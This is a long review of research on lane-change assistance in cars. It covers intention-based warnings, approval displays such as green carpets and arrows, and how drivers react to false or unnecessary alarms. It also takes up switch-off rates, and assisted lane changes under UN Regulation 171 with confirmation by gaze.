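Researchers have tried predicting the other vehicles' movements, as the seven drivers wanted, but mostly without human drivers. The University of California's *Anticipatory Lane Change Warning Using Dsrc* describes a patented system that links cars by short-range radio. It appears to be the system behind the simulation that Tanshi and Söffker cite. It predicts how the driver's car and nearby cars will move over the next few seconds, and advises the driver not to start a lane change, or to abandon one, if the gap is about to close. The radio link allows it to include a car hidden behind a lorry. The 30% fall in potential accidents came from simulated traffic, including rush hour on a motorway in Ohio, and average speed changed by less than 1%. The benefit depends on other cars having the radio, which most don't.

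The warning system in *Interaction-aware Lane-Changing Early Warning System in Congested Traffic* needs no radio link in principle. Its network predicts the paths of all the vehicles around the driver and checks every pair for a collision. This includes pairs that don't involve the driver's car, because pulling into a tight gap may force the car behind to brake and a third car to run into it. The warning indicates only whether the danger is in front or behind. The researchers used drone footage of 173 lane changes at one motorway entrance, then tested the system on simulated drivers.

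*Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (2026) found in simulation that a car that predicted another vehicle's lane change responded about 2.5 s earlier than one that waited to see it, and avoided a collision that the waiting car did not. Braking early cut its peak deceleration by 31.5%, and steering away cut it by 91%. In another simulation, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a collision-avoidance system with intention recognition began its manoeuvre about 1 s earlier than one without.

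In both simulations, the car immediately acted on every prediction. A driver has to notice the warning, believe it and respond. With Wakasugi's slow response time of 0.89 s, a driver who chose to act would have about 1.6 s of the 2.5 s left.

Drivers did worse with the warnings when the car was behind them in the left lane, even though the Duisburg-Essen thresholds allow an extra 2.5 s for vehicles in the target lane. Fu and colleagues cite research suggesting that a warning half a second ahead of the danger would prevent 50% of collisions, and one a full second ahead 90%, but extra time does not seem to have improved safety so directly here.

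## What does an approval display tell the driver, and does it help?

When a warning system stays silent, the driver learns very little about whether it is safe to change lanes. The driver behind the lorry may hear nothing because the left lane is free, but also because the radar missed a car, the software misjudged her intention, or the approaching car is just outside the warning threshold. ISO notes in its 2026 standard that a lane change may be unsafe even when the system gives no warning.

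An approval display tells the driver that the manoeuvre they seem to intend is safe, where a warning system would stay silent. An approval is harder to get right than a warning because the system has to establish that no vehicle is too close, rather than find one that is. This depends on how far its sensors reach and whether anything blocks their view.

### Two thresholds with silence between them

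Tanshi and Söffker added three approval images to their head-up display, one for each predicted manoeuvre, to encourage cautious lane changes. The approval threshold for each vehicle is its warning threshold plus 2 s:

*θ*ₐ(*m*, *i*) = *θ*(*m*, *i*) + 2

For a left change, the time to collision (TTC) has to be at least 7.5 s for vehicles in the left lane, 6.5 s for the vehicle ahead and 6 s for the one directly behind. For lane keeping, the minimums are 6 s for the vehicle ahead, 5 s for the one behind and 5.5 s for vehicles on the left. Presumably every vehicle has to meet its minimum before the approval image appears. The image stays up for 2 s, as a warning does, but the paper mentions a voice only for warnings.

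The table applies the rule when the forest predicts a lane change to the left while the driver is doing 100 km/h and the car in the left lane is doing 130 km/h.

| Distance behind | TTC | Display | If she sets off now, at the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 4.8 s | Warning | 19 m, TTC 2.3 s |
| 55 m | 6.6 s | Nothing | 34 m, TTC 4.1 s |
| 70 m | 8.4 s | Approval, if the other vehicles allow it | 49 m, TTC 5.9 s |

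The silent band, where the display shows neither approval nor a warning, runs from 46 m to 62.5 m at this closing speed and widens as the closing speed rises. A driver who sets off inside it still crosses the line with a TTC of 3 to 5 s, which meets the 3 s standard behind the warnings. Withholding approval from these manoeuvres is a sensible precaution, because without the band a small measuring error could flip the display from approval to warning.

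The approval goes out of date almost as soon as the driver has read it. Suppose the car is 63 m behind when the image appears. When the image disappears two seconds later, the car is 46 m behind and its TTC is about to fall below 5.5 s. If the driver spent those two seconds checking the mirror one last time and then pulled out, she would hear "collision risk" about a car that had just met the criterion for approval.

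A threshold of 7.5 s also requires a long detection range to the rear. A car approaching at 200 km/h closes on a driver travelling at 100 km/h at 27.8 m/s, so the sensors have to confirm that no such car is within 208 m. That closing speed exceeds the 20 m/s that ISO requires its highest class of system to handle, and the optional curve rating for that class's speeds covers only curves with a radius of 500 m or more. A notice of these limits in the owner's manual may be enough for a system that only warns, but an approval shown beyond them could be wrong.

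### Useful for staying put, too late for moving over

Drivers said the images were useful during lane keeping, but more than half said they were not useful for lane changes because they usually appeared when the manoeuvre was nearly over. Tanshi and Söffker conclude that adding two seconds to the warning thresholds was unsuitable and led drivers to mistrust the system. The questionnaires they describe asked about acceptability, usefulness and whether drivers wanted to use the system, but not directly about trust, so the mistrust is their interpretation.

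The extra two seconds are probably not the main reason approvals come late. When a car approaches from behind at a steady speed, its TTC only falls, so if it is too low for an approval when the driver starts to move, it will still be too low a second later. A stricter threshold therefore makes approvals rarer, but usually not later.

Late detection explains the complaint better. In Deng's harder test, the random forest detected 95% of lane changes only in the last second before the crossing. If the image appears then, the driver has already been turning the wheel for about a second, and the image stays up until a second after she has entered the new lane. The training labels make this worse by discouraging predictions before the turn signal, and by then the driver has already decided to change lanes.

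The thresholds could cause the delay in one case. Suppose the left lane is empty and the driver is 25 m behind the lorry, closing at 5 m/s. Her TTC to the lorry is 5 s, which is too long for a warning and too short for an approval. As she crosses into the left lane, the lorry changes from the vehicle ahead to the vehicle ahead on the right, which has no threshold in a left change. If the software reassigns it at that moment, the conditions for an approval are first met just as she completes the manoeuvre. Drivers often pull out when they are already close to the vehicle they want to pass, so this could be common.

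A warning can still help after the driver has started to change lanes, because she can steer back. An approval is only useful for informing her decision, so it has to come before she commits herself and needs more lead time than a warning. The 4.4 s that Deng measured for one driver in a live test might be enough. Lane keeping goes on for minutes at a time, so an approval image for it is unlikely to come too late, but lane keeping is also the manoeuvre for which a driver least needs permission.

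### The red and green carpet

In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2019), a green display came in time because it didn't depend on predicting the driver's next manoeuvre. The 25 participants played Angry Birds on a tablet in a simulated car that drove itself at 110 km/h. When the car was 12 s from a vehicle doing 58 km/h, the seat vibrated to tell them to take over, and they then had to choose between overtaking and braking.

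A group of cars was approaching in the left lane at 150 km/h. In half of the cases it was 165 m behind, about 15 s away, and there was room to change lanes. In the other half it was 50 m behind, or 4.5 s, and the right choice was to brake and wait. (The paper gives the 15 s as 1 s, which must be a misprint.) Each participant met both situations three times with each of four displays:

- Only the vibration in the seat.
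- The vibration and a blue sphere around the slow vehicle.
- The vibration and a "carpet", which was a green surface on the left lane if it was free and a red barrier along the lane markings if it was not.
- The vibration and an arrow, either green and pointing left or red and pointing backwards.

| Display | Lane free: changed lanes ahead of the cars | Lane free: braked | Lane free: median time to change lanes | Lane not free: waited for the cars to pass |
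|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration only | 96.0% | 12.0% | 6.97 s | 77.3% |
| Sphere | 86.7% | 33.3% | 6.65 s | 78.7% |
| Carpet | 100% | 2.7% | 5.54 s | 85.3% |
| Arrow | 100% | 6.7% | 5.54 s | 84.0% |

Drivers looked up after about 1.5 s and had a hand on the wheel after about 2 s in every condition, so the displays did not speed up their first reactions. The displays did help with the decision that followed. With the green carpet or arrow, drivers changed lanes about 1.4 s sooner than with the vibration alone, a statistically significant difference. They also braked less often when there was no need to. Eriksson and colleagues report no significance test for the success rates.

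The green half of the display mostly improved efficiency, because a "failure" when the lane was free meant that the driver let all the cars pass before moving over, which is slow but safe. The safety gain came from the red half, but even with the red barrier in view, drivers pulled out in front of the cars in about 15% of cases, compared with 23% with the vibration alone. The sphere did not help and may have done harm. It marked the slow vehicle without indicating whether the left lane was free, and some drivers may have taken it for a danger sign and braked.

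The results don't transfer directly to a driver who has been steering all along. The participants had been looking at a tablet and had to rebuild their picture of the traffic, whereas the driver behind the lorry has had time to form hers. Both situations were also well outside the silent band. Under the Duisburg-Essen thresholds, a car 4.5 s away would trigger a warning and one 15 s away an approval, so nobody had to judge a borderline gap. Every display was correct, and with the carpet and the arrow the two situations mostly or always alternated, so an observant participant could have learned the pattern.

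The green carpet stayed visible until the TTC of the approaching cars fell to 2 s, which would be risky on a real road. A lane change takes 2.5 s on Tanshi and Söffker's average, so a driver who set off just before the green disappeared would still be crossing the line when the first car arrived, unless somebody braked. Most drivers moved long before the green disappeared, so the problem didn't show up in the experiment.

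### Asking another driver to hold the gap open

An approval based on time to collision (TTC) works worst in dense traffic, where finding a gap is hardest. Suppose two cars in the left lane are 15 m apart and both are travelling at the driver's speed. Because neither car is getting closer to her, the published rule would approve a move into the space between them, leaving about 5 m in front of her and 5 m behind.

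The German Aerospace Center (DLR) addressed this situation in the European research project D3CoS. DLR's *Wer macht mir die Lücke auf?* ("Who will open the gap for me?", 2014) presents Gap Assist, an assistant that helps drivers change lanes on a busy motorway by supporting cooperation between two vehicles. *Cooperative Lane Change Assistant* (Kelsch, Dziennus and Köster, 2015) places Gap Assist within a wider idea of cooperation, in which a driver works with the automation inside the car and with other road users and intelligent infrastructure outside it.

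The approval in the Duisburg-Essen image is based on the assumption that the other car will hold its speed. An approval would have a better basis if the other driver had agreed to make room, but this requires the other driver to take part.

### What an approval could improve

The best argument for approval displays is that a warning system's silence is ambiguous. A driver who can't judge the speed of a car in her mirror gets no help from a system that stays quiet, but a green image would show her whether she can change lanes. The carpet experiment supports this, since drivers who could see that the lane was free decided sooner and braked less.

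Approvals also show that the system is working, which drivers have long wanted to know. In *Investigation of Alternative Displays for Side Collision Avoidance Systems*, a study for NHTSA, Campbell, Hooey and colleagues (1996) used static mock-ups and a simulator to show drivers a range of displays for early blind-spot sensors. The drivers valued three pieces of information: a status light when the car starts, a cautionary alert about a vehicle alongside when they don't intend to turn, and a stronger hazard alert when they do. A signal that the lane is clear was not among them. A status light can therefore show drivers that the sensors are working without indicating anything about the traffic.

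It is unknown whether approvals make lane changes safer. The Duisburg-Essen trial can't separate their effect from that of the warnings, and Eriksson and colleagues always paired green signals with red ones.

### The skipped mirror check

The main argument against approvals is that they give the driver a reason not to look, and an approval on the windscreen also draws the eyes forward, away from the space beside the car. ISO intends lane-change warnings to supplement the mirrors, not to replace them. For systems that cover only the zones behind the car, it recommends that the manual of a car with narrow-view mirrors tell drivers to turn and look beside them before changing lanes.

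A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a car is in the way. The system overlooks it once in 100 times, and so does the driver when she checks. If the two errors are independent, both fail once in 10,000 times. Now suppose that approvals lead her to skip the check in one lane change out of ten. The chance that nobody notices the car becomes

0.01 × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.00109

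or about 11 in 10,000. Skipping only one check in 100 would already double the original risk. Drivers may also skip checks with a system that only warns, if they come to read silence as permission. The crux is how much more often they do so when the car shows them a green image.

Critics of approval displays would predict quicker decisions and smaller safety margins, and there is some evidence for this pattern. *Intersection assistance* (2013) examined older drivers with a system that helped them at junctions. With the system, they paid more attention to the centre of the road and crossed faster, but they also crossed more often with a critical time to collision (TTC). These results may not apply to lane changes, which are a different manoeuvre, or to younger drivers, who may use such help differently.

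The hint from the carpet experiment is weaker. In the braking situation, about 70 m after the request to take over, drivers turned their heads less with the arrow than with the vibration alone. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the arrow may have reduced the need to check the left lane, or that drivers were staring at it. The arrow was red in that case, so a missed glance mattered little, but with a wrong green arrow it could cause a crash.

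The published rule could produce such wrong approvals, because it would let the driver pull out in front of a car that is 3 m behind her and barely gaining. If a warning system stayed silent in that situation, she would be no worse off than with no system, provided she still checked, whereas an approval would encourage her to move.

Approvals also make it less clear who is responsible. ISO holds the driver responsible for safe driving, which is easy to defend when the car only warns of dangers. It is harder to defend when the driver has just followed the car's green arrow to the left, because she would reasonably feel that the car shared the decision.

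### Alternatives to a green signal

If a designer wants a green signal, the carpet is a better choice than the arrow. Drivers rated the carpet and the arrow about equally useful, at 1.08 and 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2, and changed lanes equally fast with both. The carpet shows that there is space and leaves the choice to the driver, while the arrow recommends an action. The recommendation added almost nothing when the lane was free, so there is little reason to take on the responsibility for making it.

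A graded display avoids the jump from green to red. Sharma, Yasuda and Kuehner (2023), in *Continuous Visual Feedback of Risk for Haptic Lateral Assistance*, tested one at the Toyota Research Institute. Their system sets a critical boundary, such as the road edge, and a caution boundary inside it. Risk rises linearly from 0 at the caution boundary to 1 at the critical one. In their illustration the boundaries are 1.5 m apart, so a car 0.6 m from the edge has a risk of 0.6. This value sets both the resistance in the steering wheel and the image on the head-up display, where a symbol of the car's bonnet moves into a yellow zone that shades into red.

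Fifteen people tried the simulated system with and without the picture, for about two and a half minutes each. The picture made no significant difference to how useful or satisfying they found the system overall, but they rated the system more helpful in critical situations with the picture (1.4) than without it (0.4). When the researchers paused the drive and asked what would come next, participants correctly predicted the steering feedback 95% of the time and the picture 72% of the time. Some found the constant display distracting and wanted it only when there was a risk ahead.

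The same approach could fill the silent band in a lane change. For example, risk could rise from 0 at a TTC of 7.5 s to 1 at 5.5 s, so the car 55 m behind, with a TTC of 6.6 s, would score 0.45. The driver would see that the gap was shrinking, not just that it was acceptable a moment ago. The display could still appear too late if it waited for a predicted lane change. Showing it all the time would solve that but bring back the distraction.

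The most modest option is to show only what the car has detected, such as nearby vehicles, and let the driver judge. An incomplete display can still mislead drivers, even though it makes no claim about the manoeuvre. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) examined a display of this kind in production cars, the dashboard symbol that shows whether lane keeping assistance can detect the lane markings. Their data covered 39,800 seconds (about 11 hours) of real driving in 13 Toyota, Hyundai and Honda models.

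Nobody knows for certain when a car's camera can see the markings, so the study compared the symbol with the confidence of a separate windscreen camera and the force of the driver's steering. It used a latent-class model, a method from medical testing that estimates how often each imperfect signal is right from the pattern of agreement among them. By this estimate, the symbol showed "not detected" in only 47% of the seconds when the markings were hard to perceive. The figure was 44% for Hyundai, 46% for Toyota and 79% for Honda, whose result shows that more complete reporting is possible.

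Most of the time when the symbol showed "detected" but the separate camera's confidence was low, the driver was steering, often through a sharp turn. In the other 22% of that time, about 48 seconds per hour of driving, the driver was applying little force to the wheel. In those cases, the car wandered about 60% more within its lane over the next three seconds than when the two signals agreed, after adjusting for speed, curvature and model. Part of this difference may be measurement noise, because the car's position came from the same low-confidence camera, but the difference was just as large on clear markings in daylight.

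A picture of surrounding vehicles would have the same weakness, but worse. If the radar misses a car, the display shows an empty space that looks exactly like a free lane, and a driver in a hurry will read it as an approval. The picture would therefore also have to show the areas the sensors can't cover, for example by greying out the left lane behind a curve or in heavy spray.

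## How do drivers react to warnings that are false or unnecessary?

A blind-spot light that comes on beside an empty lane, perhaps because the radar has mistaken a crash barrier for a car, is a false alarm. If the light comes on for a car the driver has already seen in her mirror, the alarm is unnecessary, but the system has worked as intended and she can see why the light is on. A system that predicts drivers' intentions can also give a false alarm by warning a driver about a lane change she never meant to make.

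Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, classify alarms by whether the designers meant the system to sound in that situation, whether the driver can tell what set the alarm off, and whether it helps the driver. An accurate alarm meets all three criteria, an unnecessary alarm meets only the first two, and a false alarm meets none. Whether drivers can tell what set an alarm off seems to strongly affect whether they go on responding.

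### Compliance and reliance

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. A driver complies when she hears "collision risk" and steers back into her lane. She relies on the system when she pulls out after only a quick look because she has heard no warning.

Mahr (2010), summarising earlier research, writes that more false alarms reduce compliance, meaning that people respond more slowly or ignore the alarm. More missed hazards reduce reliance, so people check the situation for themselves. If a system misses very little over a long period, the driver may come to trust it too much.

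Relying less on a warning system is not always bad for safety. A driver who has learned that her blind-spot monitor sometimes misses motorcycles will look over her shoulder. The worst case is a system that misses hazards too rarely for her to notice, because she will still be relying on it when it misses one.

### Alarms for no reason and alarms for a visible one

Lees and Lee had 64 people aged 20 to 35 drive through a simulated town at 56 km/h for about 27 minutes. Each driver met 12 harmless events, such as a car that nosed into the lane at a junction and stopped, and five dangerous ones that required braking or steering. One group of 16 had no warnings, and a second had an accurate system that sounded only for the dangerous events. A third group also got an alarm at each harmless event. A fourth got alarms for the dangerous events plus 12 extra alarms that seemed random because they came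 100 m before or after the harmless events. In the last two groups, only 29% of alarms were for dangerous events.

Drivers braked for 82% of the unnecessary alarms and 35% of the false ones. Part of this gap arises because the unnecessary alarms came when there was something to brake for. But drivers who got an alarm at these harmless events also braked more often than drivers who got none.

Earlier alarms also affected how drivers responded to real danger. In the four dangerous events that developed gradually, drivers who had received unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group, including the group whose system was always right. Those who had received false alarms slowed down less and swerved more often. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.8 with unnecessary alarms, 3.3 with the accurate system and 2.5 with false alarms. In the last event, when a parked car suddenly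 pulled out, the groups didn't differ significantly, but each driver faced it only once.

Greater compliance had a drawback, because drivers slowed by an average of 12 km/h for alarms that required no action. On a motorway, that could create a new danger if a car was close behind.

### With and without a tone

*Cooperative warning systems* (Naujoks, Kiesel and Neukum, 2016) compared false alarms with unnecessary ones and also varied how urgent the warning was. The system warned drivers of road users they couldn't see, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. A car could detect such dangers using radio data from other vehicles or from sensors at a junction. A head-up display showed the situation and the direction of the danger two seconds before the driver would have had to brake hard. Half of the assisted drivers also heard a tone.

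Each of the 80 participants met 12 dangerous situations in about 45 minutes. Twenty drove without warnings, and the other 60 were split into six groups of ten. Some groups received only the 12 correct warnings, while others also received eight false or eight unnecessary ones, which made their system 60% reliable. The table shows how often drivers had a near miss, defined as coming within one second of the point of conflict.

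| Warnings received | Picture and tone | Picture only |
|---|---|---|
| 12 correct | 12% | 6% |
| 12 correct, 8 false | 19% | 9% |
| 12 correct, 8 unnecessary | 1% | 16% |

Without warnings the figure was 78%, so even the unreliable systems helped a great deal. Drivers in all the assisted groups also started braking 0.9 to 1.2 s earlier than unassisted drivers. With the tone, drivers who had received false alarms braked 0.13 s later than those with the reliable system, and drivers who had received unnecessary alarms braked 0.15 s earlier. At 50 km/h, a car travels less than two metres in 0.13 s. With the picture alone, reliability made no significant difference to braking or near misses.

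Naujoks and colleagues recommend less urgent warnings for this reason, since drivers may forgive a wrong warning more easily if it is silent and visual. The evidence for that advice is thin. The combined effect of reliability and tone on braking was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). The near-miss analysis also appears to treat the 120 events in each group as independent, although they came from only ten drivers. Unnecessary alarms were associated with the fewest near misses when there was a tone and the most when there wasn't, which looks more like chance differences between small groups than a real effect.

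False alarms lowered drivers' ratings of the system with or without a tone, but affected their driving only when there was a tone. Drivers rated the helpfulness of the warnings at 4.8 out of 5 for the fully reliable system, 4.35 for the one with unnecessary alarms and 3.75 for the one with false alarms. But all three groups were about equally willing to use the system every day.

Two differences limit how well these experiments apply to lane changes. In the study by Naujoks and colleagues, parked cars or oncoming traffic hid the hazard, so drivers couldn't check an alarm before acting on it, whereas a driver changing lanes can look in the mirror. Alarms also came far more often than collision warnings do in real cars. Lees and Lee's drivers got up to 17 in under half an hour, while a US field test they cite had about one per 100 miles. The evidence on unnecessary alarms is also mixed. An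 earlier simulator study cited by Naujoks and colleagues found that they reduced compliance, as false alarms did.

### How many drivers switch the warnings off

Drivers who are tired of a warning can often turn it off, and short simulator sessions cannot measure this. IIHS researchers have checked the settings of cars brought in for servicing. *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies* reports their 2016 findings, and IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) gives newer figures. In Britain, the consumer organisation Which? surveyed more than 1,500 drivers in January 2025.

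| Source | Lane warning or lane keeping | Blind-spot monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS, cars observed in 2016 | On in 51% of 983 cars | On in 99% |
| IIHS, 2024 | On in 87% of nearly 2,400 cars | No figure |
| Which?, 2025 | 42% of drivers switch it off at least sometimes | 30% switch it off at least sometimes |

The American and British figures conflict less than they appear to. A driver who switches lane keeping off on one journey in ten counts towards the 42%, but their car would have the system on in nine checks out of ten. Many European cars also switch the system back on at every start.

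Drivers dislike lane-departure warning partly because it alerts them when they change lanes without signalling, and they may experience these alerts as false alarms. In an earlier IIHS study of Hondas, two-thirds of the cars had lane-departure warning turned off, according to Automotive Fleet, while only one had forward collision warning off. Ian Reagan, who led the study, told ITS International that people may not accept the feature if they consider it "a turn-signal nanny".

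Drivers' reactions also depend on the type of alert. According to IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017), beeps seemed to annoy people more than seat or steering wheel vibrations. In the 2024 study, the two carmakers that still used visual and audible lane alerts had substantially lower rates of use than the other four. The difference was even larger for speeding alerts, which were on in 71% of cars if they were visual and 14% if they were audible.

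Systems were also on more often when drivers could disable them only through a menu than when they had a button, and the share of models with a menu rose between the two surveys. The increase from 51% to 87% in systems switched on therefore came largely from better alerts and from controls that made the systems harder to switch off. IIHS doesn't credit any of it to predicting what the driver intends.

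Switching the warnings off leads to more crashes. Cicchino estimated in 2017 that if drivers had kept lane-departure warning on all the time, it would have reduced crashes by as much as in earlier studies, which had found larger benefits.

### The complaints behind Euro NCAP's change

In a Which? survey, half of the drivers who said they switched off lane keeping called it dangerous, annoying or distracting. Separately, a 75-year-old woman in Greater Manchester told Which? that her car corrected the steering as she crossed the centre line to get round parked cars. The car treated her deliberate manoeuvre as a drift, the kind of mistake an intention estimate could prevent. Other causes are harder to fix this way. The University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives*, which reports that nearly 45% of drivers have turned lane-keeping assist off, also lists winding roads, roadworks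 and faded markings as causes.

Many of the complaints in Europe are directed at Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and gives them star ratings. In *Is technology ruining new cars?*, Passingham reports that Euro NCAP's secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, has complained that carmakers installed poor systems "just to get the points". In the same article, an engineer at Thatcham Research, which assesses cars for insurers, says that making a car as safe as possible often conflicts with minimising false interventions.

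Euro NCAP (2025) said it was including everyday driving in its 2026 ratings partly because consumers had criticised "annoying warnings or intrusive interventions". Its president, Céline Vallaude, said in an interview for Campbell's *Bring Back Buttons* (2025) that the organisation was encouraging systems that "better interpret driver intentions". Auto Bild's *Assistenzsysteme im Auto* reported in November 2026 that only 35% of drivers were "very satisfied" with their assistance systems and that false alarms were reducing acceptance.

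Most drivers don't reject driver assistance systems altogether. In a British survey for Thatcham, reported in What Car?'s *Majority of UK drivers feel safer with driver assistance systems, research finds*, more than half said the systems had prevented a collision, and 23% found them intrusive or distracting.

### Would fewer warnings bring more compliance?

Tanshi and Söffker assume that drivers will take warnings more seriously if the system gives only those relevant to the intended manoeuvre. As an invented example, suppose that a blind-spot monitor lights up 600 times in ten hours of motorway driving, and that the driver needs the warning once, because she is about to pull out in front of a car she hasn't seen. A filter that recognises 95% of her lane changes and lets through 5% of the other warnings would leave about 31. The share of warnings she needs would rise from one in 600 to about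 one in 33.

That is a big improvement, but 32 of every 33 warnings would still be unnecessary. She would also lose some protection, because the gated light would fail to come on for the unseen car one time in 20, whereas the ungated light would always have come on. With failures this rare, she would probably go on relying on the system.

Both experiments support the claim to the extent that the gate removes false alarms, particularly if the warning is audible, like the Duisburg-Essen voice. The best practical case for a gate is lane-departure alerts, which irritate drivers who change lanes on purpose without signalling. Many of these drivers switch the alerts off.

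The case for gating blind-spot warnings is weaker. Most of the irrelevant ones are unnecessary rather than false, because there is a car in the next lane and the driver can see it. In both experiments, drivers who received these extra alarms responded to real danger no worse than drivers who received only correct ones, at least when the alarm made a sound. In 2016, almost everyone also left the blind-spot light on. Drivers may still ignore a light they leave on, and Naujoks and colleagues warn that the effects of unwanted alarms may grow over months of use. Kass's dissertation on when drivers find alarms unnecessary describes situations in which correct alarms produced little or no response. These are good reasons to suspect that drivers stop noticing the light, but they don't show that removing most of its activations would make drivers respond to the rest.

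Gating warnings on a predicted lane change could make them harder to understand. An ungated light comes on whenever a car is alongside, which is a rule any driver can learn. A gated warning might appear for one passing car and not for the next, depending on a prediction the driver can't see. If she wasn't planning to change lanes, the warning would seem random, and in Lees and Lee's experiment it was the seemingly random alarms that damaged trust and compliance. A poor gate could therefore reduce compliance overall by replacing many understandable alarms with a few baffling ones.

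Reinmüller (2019) notes that driver-adaptive assistance systems are expected to improve both safety and acceptance, but that their effect on drivers' behaviour remains unclear.

### An experiment that could decide it

An experiment could settle whether fewer warnings make drivers more compliant by having the same drivers use two systems in the same traffic, one that warns only when it predicts a lane change and one that warns regardless of the prediction. The pictures, sounds and thresholds would be identical. At a few planned moments, when the driver starts to move towards an occupied lane, both systems would give the same warning at the same time, so the only difference would be the warnings the driver had received before. If drivers steered back sooner or more often with the prediction-based system, fewer warnings would have made them more compliant.

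A third system should drop as many unneeded warnings as the gate does, but choose which ones at random. If drivers responded equally well to it, the benefit would come from having fewer warnings, not from matching them to drivers' intentions, and a much simpler rule could achieve it.

Drivers' reliance on the warnings needs a separate test. In some planned lane changes, the system would fail to detect the driver's intention and give no warning, and the researchers would record whether the driver had checked the mirror and how close she came to the other car. Without this test, the system could appear successful because it improved responses to warnings, even if drivers checked less and got into trouble when no warning came.

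Because each driver would try both systems, about 34 people would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between them. The Duisburg-Essen trial could reliably detect only differences almost twice that size. Distrust learned from one system could carry over to the next, so half of the drivers would have to start with each system, and the sessions should be days apart. A later stage should put the systems in people's own cars for several months, with an off button, because drivers who tolerate a warning for an hour in the laboratory may not tolerate it in everyday driving.

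## What changes when the car does the steering?

Lane centring turns the steering wheel to hold the car in the middle of its lane. Adaptive cruise control sets the speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead. A car using both is partly automated (Level 2), and the driver behind the lorry can decide to overtake without changing how the car moves. The car stays parallel to the lane markings, and the cruise control slows it to the lorry's 82 km/h. A predictor trained on manual driving would classify this as lane keeping.

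### The cues that disappear

*Intention-Based Lane Changing and Lane Keeping Haptic Guidance Steering System* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a steering aid whose predictor has six inputs: how far the driver's head is turned, the steering-wheel angle, the car's speed, acceleration and heading, and its distance from the next lane. The drivers steered and worked the pedals themselves, so all six inputs reflected what the driver was doing, but in a partly automated car the software controls all of them except the head.

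Tanshi and Söffker's forest would lose almost as much. Lane centring and cruise control would take over the speed, heading and steering angle, leaving the turn signal as the only useful sign of what the driver wants. The traffic inputs would also become less useful. Once the cruise control has matched the lorry's speed, time to collision is no longer defined, so the driver's reason for overtaking disappears from the data. The car still has her set speed of 100 km/h and her actual speed of 82 km/h, and a predictor for such cars should probably use the difference.

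The opposite error is also possible. When the car moves into the left lane by itself, its heading and steering angle look like those of a driver changing lanes, so the forest would predict a left change even if the driver hadn't noticed the manoeuvre.

The software can still use the turn signal, gaze and head movement, and the torque (turning force) that the driver's hands apply to the wheel, but each has a drawback. A car that changes lanes for itself also switches on its own indicators, so the software has to check the lever instead of the lamps. Torque shows that the driver is pushing against the lane centring even if the wheel hardly turns, but only while her hands are on the wheel. *Shift the gaze*, by Illgner, Miličić and Baumann, cites research that found drivers tend to supervise less with their eyes the longer they use a Level 2 system.

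### Three ways to start an assisted lane change

How much the prediction matters depends on who decides to change lanes. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the rules for approving Level 2 systems in Europe, Japan and many other countries. It comes from UNECE, the United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules, and distinguishes three kinds of manoeuvre.

| Lane change | What has to happen first | What a predicted intention could do |
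|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | The driver explicitly commands it | Prepare the car for the command |
| Driver-confirmed | The car proposes it and the driver agrees | Choose when to propose it |
| System-initiated | The car gives the driver enough notice to react | Hold the car back if the driver seems to disagree |

For a driver-initiated lane change, the regulation requires the driver to give a command without being prompted by the car. A prediction can't replace that command, but it could be useful a few seconds earlier. If the driver keeps glancing at the left mirror, the car could check for a usable gap before she requests the lane change. If the car stops a lane change that the driver has requested, it must signal this with a light and either a sound or a vibration. This is close to an intention-triggered warning, except that the car doesn't have to predict the driver's intention.

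In a driver-confirmed lane change, the car first proposes the manoeuvre on a display. It may do so only for a justifiable reason, which must still hold when the manoeuvre begins. It must not propose a lane change that it knows would force others to brake or swerve unreasonably. In the example, the reason is the lorry, and the car could use an intention estimate to wait until the driver seemed to want to overtake. She then wouldn't have to keep declining proposals when she was happy at 82 km/h. Like an approval display, the proposal implies that the left lane is free and tempts the driver to skip the mirror check.

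In a system-initiated lane change the car doesn't need the driver's agreement, so a prediction of the driver's next manoeuvre could only be used to delay or stop the change. Under the original regulation, the car should inform the driver of the manoeuvre at least three seconds ahead where possible. If the driver spends those seconds staring at something in the left lane, that is a reason for the car to wait.

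### Confirming a manoeuvre by looking

Asking drivers to confirm each manoeuvre gives them a second task besides watching the road. Illgner and colleagues, from Ulm University and BMW, cite a study in which drivers who confirmed lane changes on a touchscreen monitored the traffic less than those who confirmed with a natural action such as steering. They therefore want to combine monitoring and confirmation in one action. Before entering a roundabout, a driver looks at the approaching traffic and then at the path she is about to take, and the car could treat that shift of gaze as her consent.

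A study in a moving-base simulator tested whether the shift also occurs when the car is driving. The participants, 124 BMW employees who had used lane centring before, travelled through a town, along a country road and into a city. One version of the car waited at roundabouts, junctions and some traffic lights until the driver pressed the accelerator or a button. The other went ahead once the driver had looked in the necessary directions and the way was clear. An experimenter watched the drivers and triggered these manoeuvres, so no software had to interpret the drivers' gaze.

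The researchers recorded the eye movements of 54 drivers. In the version without a button, the share of drivers looking at the planned path rose by about 6.5 percentage points per second over the eight seconds around the start of the manoeuvre. At one roundabout, the car was made to set off in front of a vehicle with right of way, and the share fell by 6.6 points per second as drivers turned to look at the danger. The average share over the eight seconds was almost the same in the two cases, at 57.7% and 55.3%, so only the direction of change distinguished them. The evidence for the dangerous case comes from a single roundabout.

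A simple rule would be less reliable than the curves suggest. Within a second of the start, 29 of 30 drivers looked at the path for at least 0.2 s. But drivers looked at the path more than half the time anyway, so nearly everyone would do this in any two-second window, whether they agreed or not.

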